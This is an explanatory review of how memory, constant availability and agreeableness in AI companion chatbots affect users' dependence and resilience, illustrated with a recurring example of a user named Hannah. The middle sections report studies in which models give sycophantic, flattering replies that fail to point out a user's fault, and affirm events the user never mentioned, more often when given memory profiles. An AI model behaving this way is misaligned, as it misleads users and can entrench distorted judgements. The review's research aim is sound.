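# How memory, constant availability and agreeableness in AI companions affect dependence and resilience

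## AI companions, emotional support and dependence

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose. Replika gives each user a companion with a name, an avatar and a personality, and Character.AI lets people chat with characters that they or other users invent. People also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Hancock, Yang and colleagues call companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category" in *AI Companions* (2026), a report from a workshop that Stanford University organised with the AI developer Anthropic. On that view, any chatbot that converses well enough can have the benefits and risks of a companion.

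*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 110 people who already used AI companions to talk to a chatbot with no particular character once a week for four weeks. From the third week, they began to see the chatbot more as they saw their own companion. But the product seems to matter too. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes surveys in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. People who sign up for Replika probably already want closeness, so the product alone may not explain the gap.

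Therapeutic chatbots differ from open-ended companions in that they deliver a structured mental-health programme. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* and found the strongest support for short-term relief of symptoms in trials of therapeutic chatbots. They found much thinner evidence that open-ended companions reduce loneliness in a lasting way.

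AI companion use is common, especially among teenagers. The nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. According to De Freitas's summary, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% did so daily. A third had chosen a companion over a real person for a serious conversation. The figure for companion use among US adults is about 16%, according to an AP-NORC poll published in July 2025 and cited in Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). The adult figure is not closely comparable with the 72%, which includes teenagers who tried a companion only once.

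Emotional reliance is less common than use. In a UK survey of 750 people by Cambridge's Bennett School (October 2025), nearly 1 in 20 reported relying on AI for emotional support, and 1 in 50 had chosen time with an AI companion over time with a person. All of these surveys are more than a year old and probably understate use today.

### Memory, availability and agreeableness

*Persistent memory* is information about the user that the software stores and reuses in later conversations. One common form is a memory profile, a short summary of the user that the software builds from past conversations and gives to the model before it replies, so the user doesn't have to start over each time. *AI in Psychotherapy* links answers personalised in this way to a feeling of being known. A commentary in *Psychiatric Times* goes further and argues that memory deepens emotional dependence, but it has no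 data of its own on this point.

*Constant availability* means that the user can start a conversation at any hour and continue it without the companion tiring or leaving. A companion costs little or nothing, and Hwang and colleagues point out that users need not worry about annoying it by coming back too often. Few friends or therapists could offer the same. *Human 2.0* summarises interviews with 21 Replika users in which constant availability was one of the main themes. Users also mentioned that the companion tended to agree with them and that the app could become addictive.

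*Agreeableness* is a companion's general tendency to please. It covers warmth and sycophancy, which are easy to confuse. Warmth is a friendly and caring manner, and it is compatible with disagreeing. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. Researchers call it social sycophancy when the unwarranted approval concerns the user's actions, perspective or self-image rather than a factual claim. Warmth and sycophancy often occur together because the training that makes a model polite and supportive can also make it more deferential, as Li and colleagues note. But the concern about harm is mostly about sycophancy. *Tool or Companion* warns that too much validation can reinforce distorted or even delusional thinking.

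### Safe haven and secure base

Suppose a user, Hannah, has quarrelled with her closest friend, Joan, and cannot sleep. At 2 a.m., when nobody she knows is awake, she opens her companion and types out the story. The companion's memory profile includes an earlier falling-out, in the spring, which ended when Hannah rang Joan to apologise.

The night could go well. The reply is kind and mentions the spring quarrel as a reminder that Hannah and Joan have made up before. It also suggests that Joan may have had a point about one of Hannah's remarks. Hannah drafts a short message to send in the morning, puts the phone down at half past two and sleeps. She and Joan talk the next day.

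It could also go badly with the same app and the same stored facts. This time the companion cites the spring quarrel as proof that Joan has never valued her. Hannah feels understood and keeps typing until four, since nothing in the conversation gives her a reason to stop. She oversleeps, leaves Joan's call unanswered and tells the companion about it that evening.

The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and the people who look after them, and later researchers extended it to adults. *Attachment* is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to another, is distressed by separation and turns to the other for comfort. An attachment figure serves as a *safe haven* when a person goes to it in distress and comes away calmer. It serves as a *secure base* when the bond gives the person the confidence to go off and explore, pursue goals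 and deal with other people.

Hannah had a safe haven on both nights, but she also had a secure base on the good night, because that conversation helped her go back to Joan. Whether a feature provides a secure base is therefore a useful test of whether it helps beyond the moment. But the test is demanding. An hour of comfort is worth something in itself, and a person who has no one like Joan to ring may need a good deal of comfort before anything else becomes possible.

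*Dependence* is reliance that the user struggles to control or that displaces sleep, work or other relationships. Frequent use or affection alone is not dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* observes that people with similar amounts of use can differ in what they use the AI for: casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central part of managing their emotions. *Resilience* is the ability to cope with difficulty and keep up other sources of support, including when the companion is unavailable. If the app were down the next time Hannah quarrelled with someone, what she did instead would show how resilient she was.

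### Do users form true attachments?

De Freitas, a researcher at Harvard Business School, argues that people form attachment relationships with AI companions, on the grounds that users show all four established markers of such a relationship.

The first marker is the wish to stay close. In interviews, 14 Replika users described daily sessions lasting from minutes to hours, and some kept the app open while they worked or made it part of going to bed. The second is distress at separation. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users' posts on Reddit became sadder, and many expressed longing for the old companion. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, and only losing a pet ranked higher. Their expected disappointment was not noticeably higher than for other products, which suggests something closer to grief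 than to a customer's annoyance.

As evidence that companions can provide a safe haven, De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to one temporarily eased loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger did. De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for a secure base is weaker. In one six-week study, students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students without the app. In the Common Sense survey, 18% of teenagers used companions to practise social interactions. Neither result shows how companions compare with other kinds of support, and teenagers who practise a conversation with a companion may not go on to have it with a person.

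De Freitas also argues that companions provoke these responses with unusual force, since they are always available and reliably validate feelings without seeming to judge, which human partners cannot match. (Some apps also simulate distress, which draws on the user's wish to give care as well as to receive it.)

A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* reached a more sceptical conclusion the same year. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo assessed 12 original studies of social robots and chatbots against strict definitions. The team defined attachment as a stable bond that serves all four functions, and addiction as loss of control, use that crowds out the rest of life, or use that continues despite real harm. People in these studies formed connections that were meaningful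 to them, but the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

For example, one of the 12 surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These figures do not show whether the students would be distressed without Replika, or whether it helped them act more confidently elsewhere.

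The review itself has weaknesses. The records of its first literature search were lost, so the team had to check and rebuild its list of studies, which it does not claim is exhaustive. The twelve studies cover robots, scripted chatbots and modern language models, so there are few on any one technology. Failing to demonstrate attachment also does not show that there is none, particularly if most researchers never measured all four functions.

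Much of the disagreement is about whether one person must show all four markers of attachment towards the same companion, as the stricter definition roughly requires. De Freitas collects evidence for the markers from different studies of different people, including several studies by De Freitas's own research group. This evidence makes a good case that companion users show attachment-like behaviour, but it does not establish that any one user meets the stricter definition. Neither side has much evidence on whether a companion can serve as a secure base, and for someone in Hannah's position that question matters more than whether her bond counts as attachment.

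Researchers also disagree about whether people can be addicted to chatbots. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept, and *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* notes that there is no official clinical diagnosis. But PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports an analysis of 334 Reddit posts and comments in which users described chatbots dominating their thoughts and failed attempts to quit, both of which match established criteria for behavioural addiction. Such posts are good evidence that some people are in serious difficulty, but they can't show how many, since people who use a companion without trouble have little reason to write about quitting.

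### What the questionnaires ask

Most of what researchers know about loneliness and dependence comes from questionnaires, and the names of the scales can be misleading. For example, the short form of the widely used UCLA Loneliness Scale has three questions about how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others. The answers show how lonely the person feels, but not where their company comes from. Someone who saw less of their friends and more of their AI companion could, in principle, score as less lonely.

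Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed a 15-item AI Attachment Scale across five studies with 1,259 participants. The scale, described in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, covers emotional closeness (feeling connected and comforted), social substitution (using AI in place of human contact) and normative regard (treating the AI as deserving respect or moral consideration). A high score on emotional closeness with a low score on social substitution would be a fairly healthy result.

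Scales of dependence and problematic use are mostly adapted from research on smartphones, social media and other behavioural addictions. They measure craving, unpleasant feelings when use stops (withdrawal), needing more use to get the same effect (tolerance) and loss of interest in other things. One scale of problematic use includes failed attempts to cut back, according to PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that such items can confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence. For example, a student who panics when ChatGPT goes down the night before a deadline may need it to finish the work without being emotionally attached to it.

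Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 adults in China using six indicators of dependence: impaired control, distress, continued use, feeling understood, relying on the companion to regulate emotions, and talking less to people offline. They present this as a nonclinical measure, so a high score is not a diagnosis. Feeling understood is an odd indicator, since people also hope for it from a friend. Similarly, *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which people who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms.

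The research that uses these scales is still fairly weak. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) rated 16 of 22 empirical studies of engagement with conversational AI as lower-leverage evidence and the other six as moderate.

Hannah would agree on the six-indicator survey that her companion understands her and that she turns to it when she is upset, whether she filled it in after a month of good nights or a month of bad ones. Her answers about losing control and talking less to people offline would differ between the two months, but a study that reports only a total score can hide that difference.

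## How persistent memory works and what it changes

Chatting with a language model does not normally change the model. Each time Hannah sends a message, the app assembles a block of text from its own instructions, her recent messages and anything else the developer wants to include, and the model generates a reply to that block. The block must fit within the *context window*, which is the most text the model can take in at once. Text outside the block has no effect on the reply. Hannah's companion brings up the spring quarrel because the app saved a note about it months ago and has just added that note to the block.

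Developers could give the model everything she has ever typed instead of notes. Some recent context windows exceed a million tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026). That is enough for a very long history, but many chatbots still condense the history into a few salient details, and which details they keep affects what the companion can say later.

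### From conversation to stored memory

One of the best-documented examples is CareCall, a voice chatbot that phones socially isolated people in South Korea. *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) describes how its memory works. At the end of each call, a language model writes summary sentences about five topics: health, meals, sleep, places visited and pets. The software stores these sentences and adds them to the model's input on the next call. It doesn't keep anything outside the five topics. A companion built this way would have a record of Hannah's insomnia and her cat, but not of Joan.

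The software then has to reconcile new information with old. *Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations* (2022), a paper on CareCall's memory, sorts pairs of old and new sentences by what the software should do with them. If the stored sentence is "Not sick" and the new one reports no particular health issues, the software can ignore the new one. If the stored sentence reports no health issues and the new one says the person has had back surgery, the software replaces the old sentence with the new one.

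*Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* (Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, an AI agent that talks by phone with older patients. After each call, a language model rereads the conversation alongside the existing list of memories. It overwrites memories that need updating, deletes those that are obsolete or contradicted, and adds new ones for anything not yet listed. A last check discards controversial or sensitive material such as passwords and political views.

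General assistants have moved in the same direction. According to Lee's *Towards Ethical Personal AI Applications* (2024), ChatGPT has been able to remember past conversations since February 2024. At about that time, Jo and colleagues noted that such features still relied on users to say what the software should keep. By 2026, ChatGPT no longer needed those instructions. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes a memory that works continuously in the background and builds a long-term profile from ordinary conversation.

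Some stored facts are easier to update than others. If a user mentions back surgery, that plainly contradicts a stored note of "no health issues". Grievances are rarely contradicted so clearly, because people are more likely to tell a companion about a quarrel than about the uneventful weeks that follow. If Hannah complains about Joan in April and never mentions that things are fine in May, nothing prompts the app to delete the complaint. The app also has only Hannah's side of the story.

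### Which memories come back

The software has to select which stored memories to include in the next block of text. If there are few, it can include them all, as the system for older patients does. A memory profile is similar, since the model receives the whole summary every time. With hundreds of separate memories, developers usually add a *retrieval* step, which ranks the memories and includes only the top ones.

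A widely copied ranking method comes from Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who built a simulated town of 25 characters, each run by a language model with its own memory. Each memory gets a score:

score = (a × recency) + (b × importance) + (c × relevance)

The weights a, b and c set how much each part counts. *Recency* starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.5% for every hour (game time, in the original) since the software last retrieved the memory. *Importance* is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns when the memory is first stored, with brushing teeth near the bottom and a break-up near the top. *Relevance* measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The software converts the text of each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the two. It then rescales each of the three parts so that its lowest value among the memories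 becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

Suppose Hannah's companion works this way and has three memories. One dates from the worst evening of the spring quarrel, when Hannah said that Joan never makes time for her. Another records that she rang Joan to apologise and they made up. The third is that Hannah has bought some tomato plants. The language model rated their importance at 7, 5 and 2. Hannah now types that she and Joan have had a row, and the memories' similarity to that message is 0.80, 0.66 and 0.10. The software last retrieved the complaint three days ago, the apology 20 days ago and the tomato plants yesterday. After rescaling, the scores are:

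| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hannah said that Joan never makes time for her | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.76 |
| Hannah rang Joan to apologise and they made up | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Hannah bought tomato plants | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If there is room for only one memory, the model receives the complaint. It might reply with sympathy that Joan has let Hannah down again, but it can't mention the phone call in the spring, which isn't in its input. If there is room for two, the model also receives the apology and could suggest ringing Joan in the morning.

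If the two dates were swapped, so that the apology came up three days ago and the complaint 20 days ago, the apology would score 2.16 and the complaint 2.00. The record of what helped last time would then rank first, although nothing about Hannah, Joan or the quarrel had changed. Recency is measured from a memory's last retrieval, not from the event itself, so each retrieval also makes the memory more likely to be retrieved again. A grievance that Hannah raises every few days will stay near the top of the list, while the phone call that ended the quarrel moves down.

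*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) argues that after retrieving a memory, a system also has to decide what role it should play, for example as evidence, as background or as outdated information to ignore. Hannah's complaint is good evidence of how she felt one evening in April, but not of what Joan is like. A reply that treats it as a fact about Joan will mislead Hannah even if the memory is accurate.

Some systems also store conclusions. In the simulated town, when the combined importance of recent events passed a threshold, the software gave the model a character's 100 latest memories and asked what larger questions they could answer. It then stored the answers as new memories, which Park and colleagues call *reflections*. A companion could usefully infer that Hannah sleeps badly after arguments. But it could also turn three complaints about Joan into the general statement that she is an unreliable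 friend, which the system could later retrieve like any other memory.

### A shared past

Memory also affects whether the companion seems like the same person from one conversation to the next. The most detailed evidence comes from *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), which analysed what Reddit users wrote about their relationships with chatbots. The researchers collected 895,600 posts from 260 communities, filtered them by keyword and used a language model to pick out posts that a teenager had probably written. From these they extracted 17,053 verbatim quotations across 3,930 posts. They used software to group the quotations by topic, then read and interpreted the groups.

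They conclude that a companion feels like a partner in a relationship because it combines three features. It responds to what the user has just said, remembers details from earlier conversations, and has a stable name, voice and personality. Memory gives the relationship a past, and the stable identity makes it seem that there is someone to share that past with. A character in a novel can have a rich personality, but it can't answer readers or remember what they said.

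The importance of a companion's memory is clearest when it fails. Users wrote out biographies for their companions, corrected the software when it lost details and saved old prompts. One described repeatedly reminding a character of things it kept forgetting. Namvarpour and colleagues call this a form of emotional labour, since the user ends up remembering for both. Jo and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Replika often lost important information about its users, which hindered bonding.

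Stored facts are only part of what makes a companion recognisable. One user wanted a familiar character back with its particular wording, emojis and excited punctuation. These come from the model and its instructions as much as from memory, so an update can make a companion feel like a stranger even when its record of the user is intact. (Some users grieve when this happens.)

A few people had trouble separating their history with the companion from the rest of their lives. One user who role-played a lot sometimes could not tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat.

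Like the Reddit posts about chatbot addiction, these accounts can't show how common such experiences are. The selection also favoured problematic experiences, because the search gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress or social difficulties, and the instructions for extracting quotations prioritised dependence and difficulty stopping. About 38% of the quotations fitted no topic, so the themes rest on roughly 10,600 of the 17,053 quotations. The researchers inferred the users' ages from what the users wrote.

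### Lock-in and privacy

A shared past also makes it harder to switch products. Friends keep their own memories of a friendship wherever they go, but Hannah's history with her companion is stored on a company's servers. The company decides how much she pays to keep using that history and which model will use it next year.

Some of the Reddit users had felt this effect. One kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable, and another considered spending money they didn't really have. Several tried to take the relationship with them. One copied old conversations into a new account to carry on with the same characters. Another thought a character could be recreated on a different service but wouldn't feel like the same companion.

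That user was probably right, given how memory works. Even if an exported file contained every fact about Hannah and every message she sent, a rival service would condense the file by its own rules, rank the memories with its own weights and pass them to a different model. The new companion would have the information about Joan but might sound nothing like the old one. A right to export one's data would therefore reduce lock-in but not eliminate it.

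Users also had little control over what was kept. One thought they had only hidden a conversation and later found that most of their older chats were gone. Another worried that the company might keep some of their data even with history switched off. Namvarpour and colleagues connect the two cases, pointing out that people can't be sure of keeping what they value or of getting rid of what they regret.

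Condensing conversations also creates a privacy problem. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* examined health information in ChatGPT logs and memory, and found that the memory shortens long conversations but keeps a disproportionate share of the riskiest details, such as diagnoses. A summariser would rate a diagnosis as important, so something a person mentioned once in passing can become a lasting part of their profile. The profile can therefore reveal more per sentence than the conversations behind it.

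Companion users have more to lose here than most, since they confide at their worst moments. Therapists must follow strict confidentiality rules, and Lee notes that a chatbot may not offer the same protection. The filter in the system for older patients catches passwords and social security numbers, but it can't remove health information, because health is what the calls are about. It is similarly difficult to filter feelings and relationships out of a companion's memory, because the facts that would embarrass Hannah most if they leaked are largely the ones that make the companion useful to her.

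### Memory in wellbeing check-ins

The clearest evidence that memory can help comes from CareCall, which makes check-in calls of two or three minutes about once a week, mostly to people who are middle-aged or older, live alone and have low incomes. Jo and colleagues compared 1,252 call logs from 66 people whose version had memory and 81 whose version did not, and interviewed nine users of the version with memory. The calls took place by late 2022, so the underlying language model was much weaker than today's.

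People who used the version with memory gave more detail about their health, and they disclosed more as they got used to the chatbot following up on earlier calls. They also reacted more positively over time. In interviews, users described the follow-up questions as personal and emotionally supportive.

Memory also had drawbacks. Some people with chronic conditions lost interest when the chatbot kept asking about a problem that would never change. Others were uneasy about the chatbot keeping track of sensitive health matters. How a chatbot refers to past conversations also seems to matter. Jo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cox and colleagues, in which a chatbot seemed more intelligent and engaging when it quoted or paraphrased what users had said before, but also raised more privacy concerns. When it referred to the past only indirectly, users doubted that it had understood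 them.

The researchers compared two groups in a real deployment and did not assign people to them at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. CareCall also differs from a companion app in ways that probably made its memory safer. The calls were short, and the chatbot placed them. In most areas, public officers monitored the recordings and got in touch if someone was skipping meals, sleeping badly or failing to answer. What people told CareCall could therefore lead to a call from a person, whereas no one else learns what Hannah tells her companion at 2 a.m.

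The newer study of older patients shows how easy it is to overrate memory. Sanz Ausin and colleagues analysed 4,415 calls with 4,189 American patients between May 2024 and March 2025. The patients' average age was 72, and most had chronic conditions such as diabetes or heart disease. Each additional memory the agent used was associated with a call 2.47 minutes longer, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater engagement.

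But a longer call also gives the agent more chances to bring up a memory, so the memories may not be what made the calls longer. Among calls that patients stayed on until the end, the difference shrank to about half a minute per memory. Patients were no more satisfied with calls that used more memories, but only 250 calls used any, so an effect would have been hard to detect. Most of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, which makes the agent.

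Even if memory does lengthen conversations, that may not benefit users. Someone might spend two more minutes with a nurse-like agent and mention an important symptom, or spend two more hours with a companion and lose a night's sleep. Researchers can't distinguish these outcomes by measuring engagement. Measuring disclosure has a similar weakness, because telling a chatbot more is useful mainly if it leads to something good. To find out whether memory itself makes the difference, researchers would need to randomly assign users to a chatbot with or without it, then ask how both groups were doing in the rest of their lives.

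### How memory can increase sycophancy

Most sycophancy is a reaction to something the user has just said, but with memory it can also be a reaction to something from an earlier conversation. As *MemSyco-Bench* points out, the software can retrieve an old belief and add it to the model's input, where it can influence the answer to a different question. *PersistBench* (2026) defines *memory-induced sycophancy* as a reply that defers to the user's stored beliefs or attributes when the question called for a neutral, factual answer. Hannah might ask neutrally whether her remark to Joan was unfair and get an answer slanted by what she said about Joan in April.

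Jain and colleagues measured this effect using real conversation histories. They asked 38 students at American colleges to use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then used a language model to condense each student's conversations into a memory profile.

The researchers then took ten requests for personal advice from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, the forum had decided that the person was in the wrong. The researchers rewrote the stories so that any student could plausibly have sent them, ended each with a version of "Was I wrong?" and put them to five models, with and without each student's history. Another language model classified the replies, counting one as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the person had done something wrong.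 On a sample of 300 replies, its labels matched the majority view of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with a memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change |

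For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate rose from under a third of replies to roughly three quarters when the model was given a short summary of the user. These models are now at least a generation old, but the differences among them suggest that the effect depends on how developers train and instruct a model, and that memory does not inevitably cause it.

The full conversations had much less effect than the summary profiles made from them. Giving the three most affected models a student's entire chat history raised sycophancy by only 2 to 12 points, although Llama 4 Scout was an exception, with a rise of 25 points. How well a model had understood the student's personality did not seem to matter. One possible explanation, which Jain and colleagues raise, is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. A model may interpret that instruction as something close to "take the user's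 side". If so, developers could reduce the problem by changing the instruction while keeping the memories.

The students also rated explanations of political topics from two of the models. The explanations leaned further towards a student's own views, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the model had accurately inferred those views. So there may be two separate effects. Almost any sign that the reply should be personal produces some agreement, but a model reflects someone's outlook only when it can infer that outlook accurately.

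A larger experiment at Meta distinguishes relevant profiles from irrelevant ones. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person. They recorded in advance whether each claim deserved agreement, so that models would not be penalized for endorsing something true. They then gave the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person.

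Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points when the matching profile came directly before the message. It rose for every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference.

The effect was weaker in long contexts. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and mathematics questions came between the profile and the message, agreement was 2.42 points above the level with no personal information. When the intervening text was a conversation with the same invented person, it was 3.53 points above. Such conversations raised agreement somewhat even without a profile, and even when they came from a different person, whereas the science questions alone lowered it slightly. Personal talk may therefore encourage agreement whoever is talking. A companion's profile of its user probably matters most at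 the start of a conversation. By four in the morning, Hannah's own messages may affect agreement more than her profile does.

The two experiments disagree on whether a profile has to match the message to have much effect. In the Meta study it did, but the students' profiles had a large effect even though they had nothing to do with the ten Reddit conflicts. The instruction to personalise may explain the difference, or the tests may, since "Was I wrong?" invites reassurance. Until someone runs both kinds of profile through both tests, the 45-point figure is best read as the effect of one prompt on one model. A typical effect may be much smaller.

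Experiments on complete memory systems help explain why irrelevant memories can do damage. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with four memory systems and with no memory, using 1,700 questions. It tested for *over-personalisation*, which includes bringing personal details into unrelated answers, giving near-identical replies to different questions, and sycophancy. Adding memory lowered the models' scores by between 26% and 61%. The memory systems kept fetching notes even for questions that had nothing to do with the user, and the models gave the notes more than twice as much weight per word as the question.

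Better recall did not solve this. With GPT-4o-mini, the system that was best at recalling facts about the user scored lower on OP-Bench than a simple one that looked up passages from old conversations. Memory also made the model more likely to side with the user in moral and social dilemmas. It made the model more likely to go along when the user referred to something they had never told it, which adds a false event to their shared history.

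Developers could intervene both when a memory is stored and when it is retrieved. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) calls for testing two methods, filtering what agents save and taking the situation into account during retrieval, and for checking how much useful personalisation survives. Hu and colleagues tried re-ranking and compressing memories after retrieval, but this helped only a little and often made the models worse at using relevant memories.

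These experiments all measured what models write, not what happened to users. Jain and colleagues could not access commercial memory features, so they built a simple version. The students in their study had used a general assistant for two weeks for everyday questions, including coursework, whereas some people have confided in the same companion for years. The Meta study used fictional people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test and warn against reading it as an estimate of how often the behavior it tested for occurs in real products.

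The results also don't show that users believe an over-agreeable reply, act on it or come to depend on the companion because of it. Repeated exposure to such replies might weaken a person's judgement, or the person might learn to discount the flattery. Hannah could read that she had done nothing wrong, suspect that the app would say so to anyone, and still ring Joan.

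## How constant availability becomes relief or habit

If Hannah wanted to talk to a person at 2 a.m., she would have to wake a friend, who might be cross, and she would owe them a favour. Otherwise she would have to get through the hours until morning without an answer. An AI companion replies within seconds and doesn't sleep, so she has little reason not to message it.

These burdens stop some people from asking for help they badly need. But they also limit how often a person asks, and waiting can be useful. By breakfast the quarrel may look smaller, and Hannah will have learned that she can get through a bad night.

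*Friction* is the disagreement, waiting, misunderstanding and limits that a person has to deal with in a relationship. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, use the term more narrowly, for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that help an anxious patient learn. In their account, friction depends on how quickly an answer comes, how fully it settles the doubt, how well it fits the particular worry, what it costs, and how often the person can ask before the other party refuses. An AI companion can remove nearly all of this friction. A friend who always answered at once and with complete certainty could too, but few friends can keep that up. The researchers don't treat friction as good in itself, since a person who never got an answer would be no better off.

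### Two paths from one message

Suppose Hannah types "Do you think Joan hates me?" and the companion replies that one quarrel rarely ends a long friendship. She feels better within a minute.

In one case, she puts the phone down, sleeps and talks to Joan the next day. The companion helped her come to that conversation rested, and the conversation settles the quarrel. The next time they quarrel, she can remember having recently sorted one out.

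On the other path, the relief lasts ten minutes. Then Hannah realises that the companion has never met Joan, so she adds some detail and asks again. The second answer is as patient as the first. Each time she asks, the bad feeling stops for a while, which makes her a little more likely to ask again. Psychologists call this *negative reinforcement*. After a few weeks, she may open the app at the first twinge of worry, before she has tried anything else. She has had very little practice at waiting for a feeling to pass, so a night when the app is down is harder for her than it would have been a month earlier.

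In the first minute, asking a companion for help with a task looks the same as asking it for reassurance. To tell them apart, Zaboski and colleagues suggest asking how the user knew when to stop. Someone who wants help stops when the task is done, such as when a message is ready to send, while someone who wants reassurance stops when the answer feels right, a feeling that can wear off. The researchers have not yet tested how reliably this question separates the two.

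There is some evidence for the first path. *Human 2.0* describes an experiment in which college students talked with an AI about either good social interactions or breathing exercises. Those who discussed social interactions reported more contact with people the next day and responded faster in a conversation with a stranger two days later. Both groups talked with an AI, so the subject of the conversation made the difference. In a separate experiment with 2,936 Americans, most of the structured wellbeing chatbots raised people's motivation to seek human therapy. An open-ended companion, by contrast, discusses whatever the user brings up, which may be the same worry night after night.

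### How much relief, and for how long

The best evidence of relief comes from experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). In one, De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people recruited online to different ways of spending 15 minutes and measured their loneliness before and after on a scale of up to 100 points.

| How participants spent 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
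| --- | --- | --- |
| Talking to an AI chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 (not a significant change) |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot lowered loneliness about as much as a person did. But the person was a stranger from the same recruitment website, so the result doesn't show that a companion is as good as a friend. The groups were also small, with 37 to 58 people each. On the other hand, the chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, which is far weaker than the models behind today's companions.

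A second experiment lasted a week. Of those who completed it, 314 people talked to a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only reported how lonely they were. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each session, with the largest drop on the first day and similar drops on the other six. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week in both groups, so the chatbot probably didn't cause that gradual decline. In a later summary, De Freitas said the benefits "do not accumulate across sessions".

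A third experiment helps to separate the effect of availability from that of the chatbot's manner. Participants talked for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots, all built on the same model. The caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points. A general assistant instructed to stay formal and impersonal lowered it by only 2.1 points, and a chatbot that handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion had no significant effect. All three were equally available, so having something to talk to was not enough. The researchers attributed much of the difference to feeling heard.

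None of these experiments tested what happens when people can use a companion as much as they like. In the week-long experiment, participants had one short session a day, and the app blocked anyone who tried to start the next day's session early. The results therefore show that limited use of a companion can provide relief, but not whether people with unlimited access would get more relief or start checking it more often.

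### People with few alternatives

Even temporary relief may be valuable to someone who has nobody to call. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, in spring 2026. About two in five used AI for company. After adjustment for health, household and other circumstances, these users scored about 1.2 points lower than non-users on a three-question loneliness scale that usually runs from 3 to 9. The gap was 1.6 points among people with relatively few ties to family and friends, and 0.7 among those with more ties.

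Users who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier than less dependent users who used it equally often and had similar ties to other people. The survey was done at a single point in time, so it can't show what caused what. AI companions may ease loneliness, or very lonely people may be less inclined to try them. Dependence may deepen loneliness or result from it.

Cost and stigma also keep people from human help. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. The largest income group earned under $20,000 a year. About half the students described Replika as a friend or companion, and gave reasons such as its constant availability and lack of judgement. Someone who fears that a counsellor or parent will think less of them may find it easier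 to confide in a chatbot first.

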